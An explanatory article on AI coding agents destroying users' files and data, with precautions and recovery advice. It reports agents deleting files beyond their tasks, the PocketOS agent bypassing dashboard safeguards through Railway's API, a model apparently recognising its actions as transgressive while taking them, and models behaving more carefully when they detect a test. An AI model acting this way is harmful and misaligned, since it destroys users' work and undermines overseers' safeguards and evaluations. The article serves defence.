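The test uses Claude Opus 4.6 to simulate the results of the model's commands instead of running them on a real computer. A simulated folder may lack the surprises of a real one, such as 614 junctions nobody mentioned. The test is probably better at measuring whether a model resists a tempting shortcut, a problem like the PocketOS case, than whether it notices that a routine cleanup is dangerous, a problem like the September case.

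Some destructive actions don't come from misunderstanding, so teaching a model to read code better wouldn't prevent them. Anthropic looked at the internal workings of Mythos 5 and found signs that the model recognised such actions as transgressive while taking them.

A model may also behave more carefully when it recognises a test. According to longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, Opus 4.7 mentioned being evaluated in fewer than 1% of transcripts from Anthropic's general behaviour audit, but more often in the simulated test for destructive actions. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimates this awareness, and that the company's graders come largely from the same family as the model they grade. The critique concludes that some of the verdicts are too confident, but not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

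There seems to be no independent benchmark of destructive actions that covers recent releases from several makers. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the security vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. It doesn't include the total number of uses, so it can't give a rate. The rate would be about 1 in 5,000 if the cases came from a million agent sessions, but about 1 in 5 million if they came from a billion. Many losses also go unreported, and some users may blame an agent for something another program did.

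### Which precautions would have helped

The table applies some ordinary precautions to the three main cases.

| Precaution | Windows junctions | Home directory | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only access for questions | No, the task needed changes | No, the task needed changes | No, the task needed changes |
| No write access outside the task | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a narrower token |
| A local commit before work starts | No, the script damaged the history too | No, if the history was in the home directory | No, the data was in a database |
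| A backup the agent can't reach | Would have restored the files | Would have restored the files | Did restore the data |
| A dry run | Yes, if it showed real locations | Probably | Yes, if it showed what used the volume |
| Confirmation by a person | Only if the person saw where the junctions led | Probably | Probably |

A programmer who only wants an explanation can give the agent read-only access to the files. This wouldn't have prevented any of the three losses, because all three users had asked for work that involved changes. It does protect against edit bias, because the agent can propose an unwanted edit but can't make it.

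When a task does need changes, the same idea applies to everything outside the task. In September, all 48,218 deletions would have failed if the agent's account had been able to read the live project but write only to the mirror. The main advantage of limiting permissions is that it works without anyone having to predict how the agent will misunderstand the files.

The usual way to do this is with a sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections a program can use. Sottiaux's investigation found that the GPT-5.6 deletions happened most often when users had turned on full access and ran Codex without a sandbox. But sandboxes also make some work harder. The user who lost 240 GB had switched to full access because the sandboxed agent couldn't create files without running Python scripts. Claude Code's built-in sandbox also doesn't work directly on Windows, as Antipov notes, and needs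 WSL2, a way of running Linux inside Windows.

yurukusa's *Three Claude Code data-loss incidents from destructive git in fourteen days* describes three users who reported between 25 April and 8 May 2026 that Claude Code had destroyed their uncommitted work with Git commands. If they had committed their work before Claude Code started, they could probably have recovered it within minutes.

A commit usually doesn't protect files the project tells Git to ignore, which often include settings and local data. It is also stored in the `.git` folder, next to the files it protects, so deleting the whole project folder deletes the commit too. The developer in the September case also needed to push the commits to another computer.

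A backup helps only if the mistake that destroys the original can't also destroy the backup. Deleting PocketOS's volume appeared to delete its ordinary backups as well. A remote copy on GitHub is better, but an agent that has the user's GitHub password may be able to overwrite it. A backup service that has a separate account and keeps old versions for some weeks is safer still. Restoring a few files now and then is also worthwhile, since many people first find out that a backup doesn't work when they need it.

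A **dry run** lists what a command would delete without deleting it. For the junctions, the list should show each file's real location and the total number of files. For a delete script like Guillemot's, the programmer can replace the line that deletes with one that prints the path it would delete. If the script prints the home directory, the programmer has found a fault without losing any files.

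The agent can write and perform the dry run itself, but a person or a separate program should check the result before the agent deletes anything. The real run should then use the approved list of files, because a new search may find different ones.

In *Critical incident*, a support thread about an agent that deleted a user's Documents folder, Cursor's staff advise that the list of commands an agent may run without asking should exclude any that delete, move or "clean" files. They also recommend running large or destructive jobs in a container or virtual machine.

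How well a confirmation prompt works depends on what it shows. In September, the developer might have seen a prompt to approve a script that deletes the old mirror, and would have had every reason to say yes, because that was the task. People who approve dozens of harmless commands a day also stop reading them. A useful prompt shows the consequence, for instance "This will delete 55,550 files, 48,218 of them outside the mirror."

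Some tools now require an agent to get permission before it runs a destructive command. Prisma's *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More* describes a database tool that detects when a popular coding agent is running it and blocks a full reset until the user explicitly agrees. This is a stronger safeguard than a line in an instruction file, but an agent can sometimes bypass the protected tool. The PocketOS agent did this by calling Railway's API directly, which avoided the safeguards in the dashboard.

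Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete alone, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving a text message. The text message seems much better, because an agent that can send a deletion request can also type a name.

Delaying the deletion may be more reliable than asking for permission, because it works even if everyone misunderstands the files at first. At the time of the PocketOS incident, Railway's dashboard kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, while its API erased them immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API and now delays deleting the backups too. If these delays had been in place in April, Crane could have undone the deletion as soon as he noticed it.

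### Recovering files after a deletion

Someone who has just lost files should stop the agent and avoid saving anything to the affected disk, because new data can overwrite the lost files. In *Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C*, Cursor's staff give the advice about the disk and also suggest trying a recovery tool and checking cloud recycle bins, earlier file versions and external backups.

Deleted files are more likely to be recoverable from older hard disks than from solid-state drives, which often clear deleted data in the background. Results vary a lot. Guillemot recovered many files from fragments, partly because copies existed in several places. The user who lost 240 GB tried four recovery tools, but only the plain text and JSON files they recovered were intact. It makes sense to ask the agent early for its log of commands, which may be the only record of what was deleted, and to run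 the recovery from a different disk.
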